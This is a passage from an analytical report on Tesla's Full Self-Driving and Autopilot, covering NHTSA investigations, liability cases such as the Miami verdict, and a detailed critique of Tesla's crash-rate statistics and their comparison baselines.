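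The other investigation is about poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can degrade what they capture. Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

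Tesla began work on a better detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labeling may have led the company to report too few crashes. The investigation was still active in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

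When NHTSA (2026) opened EA26002, it focused the investigation on whether FSD can alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". Tesla could argue that a late alert is not a defect because Level 2 never guarantees a warning, but NHTSA evidently doesn't accept that this settles the matter. Drivers can often notice fog or glare themselves, but they can't tell how badly it affects the cameras, and the same glare may also hide the car ahead from them.

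### Videos of sleeping drivers

On September 10, 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. The letter cites an NBC News count of 43 videos of such drivers, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA knew of the videos and whether it had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera or when drivers wear sunglasses or hats to defeat it.

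The forty-three videos can't be used to estimate how often drivers fall asleep, because people post what is shocking and some clips may be staged. A short clip also doesn't show whether an alert sounded a moment later. The growing number of videos may partly reflect more cars and more people filming them. Still, sleep should be the easiest kind of inattention for a monitor to detect. If even some of the videos are genuine, the system can miss inattention that a motorist in the next lane notices.

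### The driver's fault or the design's

Tesla argues, with some force, that the driver operates the car, has received clear instructions and has agreed to follow them. Huang chose to play a game at 70 mph, and drivers of ordinary cars also crash while using their phones without anyone recalling the cars. Most Autopilot users do not crash, so the design evidently does not make supervision impossible. Holding a company liable whenever customers ignore its warnings could also discourage it from selling features that make careful drivers safer.

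When NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation in 2022, it said that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the behavior is foreseeable from the system's design or operation, as quoted in IoT World Today's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Autopilot* (2022). After the Williston crash, Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop watching. Other makers' systems also showed that a company could design the steering and monitoring differently. The comparison with an ordinary car is imperfect because an ordinary car soon drifts out of its lane when nobody steers, which limits how long a driver can look away. Autopilot removes that limit, so its maker has to provide another.

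Tesla's position is mostly about who was at fault, and many of these drivers have little defense on that point. NHTSA's is about whether a different design would have prevented the crash with the same driver. A driver can be entirely to blame for looking at a phone even if a better driver-monitoring system would have saved a life. The design question is more useful to a safety regulator because Tesla can change the software in two million cars, and nobody can make a comparable change to their drivers.

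Courts, however, have to divide the blame. The Miami verdict of August 2025 concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that no car could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

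The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Most of Tesla's $243 million total therefore reflects the jury's judgment of the company's conduct rather than its share in causing the crash. Tesla said it would appeal.

The case exposes a weakness in the argument that drivers accept responsibility when they switch the system on. Benavides Leon and Angulo had accepted no such responsibility, and a warning on McGee's screen could not protect them. The verdict binds only the parties, however, and another jury might divide the blame differently.

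Marketing also affects how foreseeable misuse is. In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing around Autopilot, according to a CNBC report cited in a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had brought the case, and it gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of its licenses to make and sell cars in the state took effect. The ruling concerned what Tesla told customers, so it does not establish that the software was defective. But it makes it harder for Tesla to argue that it could not have foreseen overreliance, because a company that exaggerates what its car can do should expect some customers to believe it.

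Drivers risk taking too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, even when the operator had limited control over what happened. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

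The idea fits some of the Tesla cases better than others. A driver with a working brake pedal and ten seconds to see a truck had a great deal of control. So did McGee, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. The idea fits much better when FSD stops at a red light and then pulls out, or swings into an oncoming lane with little notice. In its 2025 document on those cases, NHTSA asks whether the driver had adequate time to respond. It also writes that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws, so a driver who did not have enough time could still be ticketed.

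## What crash records show about driver and system together

Researchers who run experiments on supervising drivers have to guess how often real systems fail. Crash rates avoid this guess because they measure the collisions that remain after drivers have corrected some of the system's errors. Tesla publishes a crash rate for FSD, and it is the best evidence for the claim that the system and driver are safe together.

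### Tesla's figures

Tesla calls a collision *major* if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and *minor* if no such restraint deploys but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The cars detect both kinds automatically. If FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, Tesla counts the collision against FSD, even if the driver had switched it off by then.

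Tesla also counts collisions regardless of who caused them. Koopman (2025), a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, calls this good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a severe critique. Counting only crashes that are the system's fault can make the total much lower. General Motors claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. Over the same distance on highways, FSD would have about 80 major collisions by Tesla's method, an unknown share of them caused by other drivers.

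The table shows the North American figures from February 2026, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The last column is FSD's miles per collision divided by each group's.

| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD engaged | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | |
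| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Tesla's page still listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles when the fleet passed 10 billion FSD miles in spring 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

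Tesla has since released figures for FSD's first months in five European countries, from April 10 to July 26, which Thai (2026) reports in *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU*. FSD covered 41.9 million kilometers on highways without a collision and 23.8 million kilometers on other roads with six. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometers on highways and 368 in 514.5 million kilometers on other roads.

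At those manual rates, the FSD cars would have had about 26 collisions on the same mix of roads. They had six, a ratio of about 4.3. Tesla's ratio of 5.2 is higher because FSD cars did more of their driving on highways, where collisions are rarer. With so few collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 2 to 12. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla's figure had fallen to 4.1 by September, after 102 million kilometers.

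### Which cars to compare with

Tesla's executives have mostly quoted the comparison with the US average, which gives the largest advantage. The finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human.

The US figure and Tesla's figure for its own cars are based on different crash counts. Tesla counts one of its cars only if that car's own restraints deployed. For the US figure, according to its methodology notes, Tesla divided the miles that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of police-reported crashes. The sample covers crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and cars often need towing after crashes that set off no airbag. The US count also appears to include every vehicle in such a crash, even one that drove away.

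Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy of Reuters criticized this mismatch in a May 2026 investigation. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the findings in a letter to NHTSA that June, which Markey's office published. They pointed out that federal data include a separate category for airbag deployments, which Tesla could have used for a more direct comparison.

Vehicle age makes the comparison even less fair. The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that is now common, so almost any new car would do well against it, with or without driving automation.

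Tesla's comparison with its own cars that lack active safety features has the same problem. Koopman notes that these cars are models from before 2014, not new Teslas with the features turned off. Tesla treats them as a stand-in for the average American car, yet off the highway they go 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 in Tesla's figure for the US average. Either their owners drive unusually safely, or the two counts measure different things.

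Manually driven Teslas with active safety features are a much better baseline. When Nebot and Berrio Perez switched to it, using Tesla's figures from late 2025, FSD's advantage fell from about 7 times to 1.7 times. Koopman calculated an advantage of 1.8 times on highways, based on 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million without it. The February totals for all roads give 2.4 times.

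(Nebot and Berrio Perez label their starting figure, 5.1 million miles per major collision, as non-highway driving. It seems to cover all roads, since the figures in Tesla's European dossier work out to about 2.9 million miles off the highway.)

Tesla accepts part of this criticism. In its notes, it describes the comparison within its own fleet as the most direct and statistically valid one, and says the US average "simply reinforces that conclusion". It also points out that the US average looks safer than it is, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. But unreported crashes are probably milder than those that set off airbags.

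Tesla's concession matters less because the company has kept using the larger number. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes an email in which a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Reuters found that these figures used US data and assumed that Teslas running FSD replaced every vehicle. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, so the claim implies that FSD would prevent roughly four in five of those deaths. Tesla's safety report does not give a fatality rate. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

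### Roads, weather and drivers

A twofold advantage over manually driven Teslas would still be a large benefit if FSD caused it. But drivers choose when to use FSD, so miles driven with it differ from manually driven miles in more than whether the system is steering.

Tesla can adjust for the type of road. Its dossier divides North American driving from January to October 2025 into four road classes, including arterials (major through roads), urban collectors (which carry traffic within a town) and local roads (mostly residential streets). The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, the computer and cameras Tesla wants to use in Europe.

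| Road class | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual with active safety | FSD's advantage | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 times | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 times | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 times | 22% | 33% |
| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 times | 4% | 11% |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 times | 100% | 100% |

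FSD does better in every row, and each difference is statistically significant. The bottom row overstates the advantage because FSD cars spend more of their time on highways. If FSD cars had driven the same mix of roads as manually driven Teslas, their advantage would have been about 1.9 times.

The same effect can make FSD appear to be getting worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in the company's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the rates in the dossier, that shift would cut the miles between major collisions by about 6%, even if FSD were as safe as before on every road.

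Tesla states that its fleet data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the maneuvers. Koopman argues that miles driven with FSD are probably easier than miles driven manually. For example, some drivers report that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. When that happens, the hardest part of the trip is counted as manual driving.

Suppose, as a rough example, that darkness, rain and heavy traffic triple the risk of a collision, and that they make up 30% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles. Manual driving would then have a third more collisions per mile than FSD driving, even if FSD itself made no difference. Adjusting for this would reduce an FSD advantage of 1.9 times to about 1.4. If FSD users were also more careful drivers, and this had an effect of the same size, the advantage would fall to about 1.1.

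The people who use FSD probably differ from those in the manual group. Koopman divides the 6.4 billion FSD miles driven by late 2025 by the roughly 2.9 million US cars equipped for it and gets about 2,200 miles per car over its lifetime. Many owners evidently use FSD rarely or never. Those who pay for it may be older, live in places with better roads, or drive more cautiously. The cars may differ too, since the manual group seems to include Teslas older than Hardware 4.

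One study narrows these gaps by comparing lane changes only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. Over seven weeks in late 2025, FSD made 163 million highway lane changes and had 8 minor collisions, while drivers made 106 million by hand and had 528. The collision rate with FSD was about 1% of the manual rate.

A hundredfold difference is hard to reconcile with the much smaller gap in highway collisions overall. People may change lanes by hand when they are in a hurry or about to miss an exit. The result also depends on how Tesla classifies a lane change that the driver takes over halfway through.

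Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. That is a little too agnostic. Tesla's data leave real room for bias, but the differences in conditions and drivers would have to be large, and mostly in FSD's favor, for FSD to be the more dangerous of the two. A smaller benefit than Tesla claims seems more likely than no benefit, at least for collisions that set off airbags.

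### Crashes that fall outside the count

NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, while Tesla's safety statistics use a five-second window. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. Koopman and the senators object that drivers can take longer. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position, struggles for eight seconds and then crashes, the crash would not appear in FSD's record.

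At the manual rates for each road class, FSD's miles in the dossier would have produced about 750 major collisions, but Tesla counted 382. Crashes left out because they happened too long after a takeover would have to number about 370, nearly as many as Tesla counted, to close the gap by themselves. That seems unlikely, and some crashes 20 or 30 seconds after a takeover have nothing to do with the automation. Counting crashes over a longer window after takeovers could still reduce FSD's advantage, and Tesla could publish the results for 10 and 30 seconds.

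Motorhead's figures imply that Tesla filed about 350 reports with NHTSA of crashes with airbag deployments between January and September 2025. For the same months, Tesla's dossier lists 322 major collisions with FSD on Hardware 4 alone. The comparison is rough, but the NHTSA total should be considerably higher because it also covers Autopilot, older hardware and a window 25 seconds longer. The Canadian collisions among the 322 explain some of the shortfall. Otherwise, either very few crashes happen in the extra 25 seconds or Tesla's reports to NHTSA are incomplete, which the agency already suspects in its investigation of FSD in poor visibility.

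The most severe crashes may also be missing, because an impact can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to count deaths. Data can also be lost when Teslas are driven manually, so the missing crashes should distort the comparison within the fleet less than the comparison with the US average.

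Tesla's figures are even less likely to include collisions with pedestrians. If a two-ton car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 40 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1.5 km/h, which is well below the 8 km/h threshold for a minor collision and may not set off an airbag. Tesla's collision rates therefore mostly reflect collisions with other vehicles and solid objects. They are little evidence of how well driver and system together protect pedestrians, although FSD now does much of its driving in towns.

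Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, said that FSD looks on the surface to be performing fairly well. But Goodall puts "very little faith in these numbers" because of what Goodall called Tesla's past deceptions, as quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. Koopman cites an example from the Miami trial over the Key Largo crash, where it emerged that Tesla had received a crash report it said it did not have.

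Distrust of Tesla is a reason to want an outside audit, but it doesn't show which way the company's numbers are wrong. Tesla says the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took part in such an audit, spending several months with the company checking the collision data in the dossier, including which driving mode each collision belonged to. That makes errors in the count less likely, but it doesn't account for some miles being harder to drive than others.

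### The comparison by the IIHS

The main independent comparison comes from the IIHS. In 2024, its researcher Jessica Cicchino found no evidence that Level 2 systems lowered crash rates. The IIHS regards these systems as convenience features rather than safety features.

These studies compare cars that have a system with similar cars that lack it, and they include all driving, whether or not the system was on. This avoids the bias that arises when drivers use the system mainly on easy roads, because a driver who switches it off before a difficult junction and then crashes still counts in the equipped group. However, including all driving also dilutes any benefit. If drivers used a system for a fifth of their miles and it halved their crashes there, their total crashes would fall by only 10%, which a study could easily miss.

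The systems in Cicchino's study were also older and simpler than FSD, and the cars' automatic braking may already have prevented many of the crashes that these systems could have affected. The result is good evidence against assuming that every Level 2 system makes driving safer, but it can't establish whether a system that drives whole routes does.

Koopman adds that Teslas have unimpressive insurance records for injury and medical claims. Those records cover all the miles driven in each model, most of them manual, and reflect how quick the cars are and who buys them. To learn about FSD from claims, an insurer would need to know which owners had it active and how far they drove with it, information that Tesla has and could share.

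### What NHTSA's crash reports can show

NHTSA has collected crash reports on Level 2 systems since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Tesla has filed about 85% of them, mainly because its cars send it crash data automatically. Many other makers learn of a crash only if a customer, a lawyer or the police tell them, and even then may not know whether the system was on. Tesla's share of the reports therefore doesn't show that its cars crash far more than other cars with Level 2.

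The order also doesn't require makers to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can turn the reports into crash rates. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, notes that Tesla's monthly crash reports rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July. FSD use also grew, from 14 million miles a day in January to 29 million by late April, according to Electrek, though the crash reports cover Autopilot as well as FSD. The rise in reports could reflect a worse system, less attentive drivers, harder roads or more driving.

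Motorhead argues that crashes have increased faster than miles driven. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla reported 414 crashes with airbag deployments off the highway, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. If FSD miles grew more slowly than crashes on each type of road, the combined record of driver and system is getting worse. Checking this would require the miles driven with each system on each type of road over the same months, which Tesla does not report to NHTSA.

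Tesla redacts the three fields in its individual crash reports that would be most useful for explaining what went wrong: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for. Koopman says no other company redacts so much.

Shortly after midnight on July 12, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 turning left in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, failed to yield to an oncoming motorcycle, according to state police. The crash killed both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the car. Lambert matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system had been engaged and gave the car's speed as 20 mph.

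Autopilot does not turn at junctions, so either FSD was making the turn or the driver had taken over shortly before. If FSD was turning, it made a dangerous error and the driver failed to catch it. If the driver had taken over, the driver may have made the error, perhaps after misjudging what the car was about to do. The public record does not show which happened.

Lambert counted four fatal crashes, with seven deaths, in Tesla's July filings and found that the public had not previously known the system was involved in any of them. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. As with the earlier counts of Autopilot crashes, a system was engaged in each crash but did not necessarily cause it.

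The senators asked NHTSA whether it had independently evaluated Tesla's safety claims, whether it had requested the underlying data, and why it accepts the redactions. They requested answers by July 6, 2026, and urged the agency to require every maker to report mileage, road type and operating conditions. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to rank companies. Detecting defects doesn't require mileage data, since a cluster of similar crashes is enough to start an investigation. But without that data, only Tesla can calculate FSD's crash rate.

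The senators also want reports of dangerous events that end without a crash. Former Tesla workers who labeled video from the cars told Reuters that they had seen FSD nearly hit children and fail to avoid a construction zone. Labelers may see an unusually large share of dangerous events, so their accounts can't establish how common such events are. But near misses are much more frequent than crashes, and reports of them could show whether the driver or luck prevented harm.

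### What a good combined record proves

If better data confirmed Tesla's result, and FSD drivers had about half as many serious collisions as the same people driving the same roads by hand, that would strongly support supervised use as people now practise it. The total would already include crashes by drivers who text, doze or react too late. Even if drivers' vigilance lapses as laboratory studies suggest, the system would, on balance, have prevented more crashes than those lapses allowed.

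Tesla's crash record offers some evidence on whether drivers become careless enough, as the system improves, to cancel the benefit. Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per million FSD miles fell by 43% on urban collectors, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. If the drivers and roads stayed similar, the system's improvement outweighed any decline in supervision. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times over the same period, so many of the drivers must have been new to it. On highways the FSD rate rose by 17%, though this could easily be due to chance.

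The same record would not show how often drivers catch dangerous errors. Excluding collisions that others cause, one major collision per 5.3 million miles is consistent with the earlier worked example, in which the system makes an error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99.8% of them. It is equally consistent with an error every million miles and a catch rate of only 81%. Without a driver, the first system would be far more dangerous than the second.

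Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities come closer to measuring the driver's contribution. Trained safety drivers supervised more than 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and similar features. Tesla counted an encounter as a failure if the driver had to intervene to keep the driving safe or legal. This happened in about 1% of encounters overall, 2.5% of those with traffic lights and 7% of those with stop signs. The tests covered roughly 23,000 kilometers, so there was about one failure every 10 kilometers, though a single intervention may be counted in more than one category.

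Tesla reports no safety-critical events in these tests. The drivers may have caught every dangerous error, which would be an impressive result for professionals who knew the routes were difficult. It may also be that none of the 2,267 failures was dangerous, in which case the tests don't show how well drivers catch dangerous errors. Either way, the tests don't show how well an owner would supervise the system on the way home from work.

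Another clue comes from Tesla's European engineering cars, whose operators it trains to intervene as little as possible. On local roads, automatic emergency braking activated slightly more often per mile in these cars with FSD than in manually driven customer cars. When North American customers used FSD on such roads, the rate was 84% lower than in manual driving. Perhaps customers prevent many close calls by intervening early, while the European operators let them develop. However, the European figure is based on only 37 activations over 54,000 miles and several software versions, and on urban collectors the engineering cars did much better than manually driven cars. The data are too limited to support a conclusion, but a larger comparison of this kind could show how much drivers contribute.

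Tesla's evidence about driver fatigue is hard to interpret. On highways, its monitoring system detected a third as many fatigue events per mile with FSD as in manual driving, whereas simulator studies have tended to find the opposite. FSD may be less tiring, or people may use it on shorter or earlier trips. The detector may also rely partly on how someone steers, as Ford's drowsiness check does, so it could miss fatigue while FSD is steering.

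Measuring how safe the system is alone requires running it without a supervising driver, as Tesla now does with its robotaxis, which use a modified version of FSD. According to Motorhead, they had covered nearly two million miles without a safety monitor by the end of September 2026 and had 24 reported crashes. These include minor crashes, so the rate can't be compared with the airbag figures. At a rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, fewer than one would be expected in that distance, so even a record of no major collisions would have proved little. Remote operators also sometimes take over the driving, so the robotaxis' record doesn't reflect the network's driving alone.

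A combined record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. If Tesla loosens its driver monitoring, the system may make errors at the same rate while drivers miss more of them, and the old crash statistics won't reflect the change. Nebot and Berrio Perez want results broken down by type of user because averages can also hide a group for whom supervision works badly. For example, a system could halve collisions overall but increase them among drivers who react slowly.

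The distinction matters in Tesla's European application. One of the exemptions Tesla requested would let FSD start maneuvers even when the monitoring system has detected that the driver is distracted. In support, the company cites the low collision rate during lane changes and notes that only 2.5% of them came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. But if drivers were attentive in nearly all of these lane changes, the low collision rate is very weak evidence about what happens when drivers are distracted.

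Tesla has the data to examine directly how much the safety of FSD lane changes depends on the driver's attention. In two months of late 2025, about 13 million FSD lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a driver-monitoring warning. At average rates, these would produce no more than one or two collisions, but nearly 3,000 forward-collision warnings and about 90 emergency-braking events. If these warnings and braking events were no more common after a monitoring warning than without one, Tesla could argue that the maneuver is safe with a distracted driver. Much higher rates after a monitoring warning would mean that safety depends substantially on the driver's attention.
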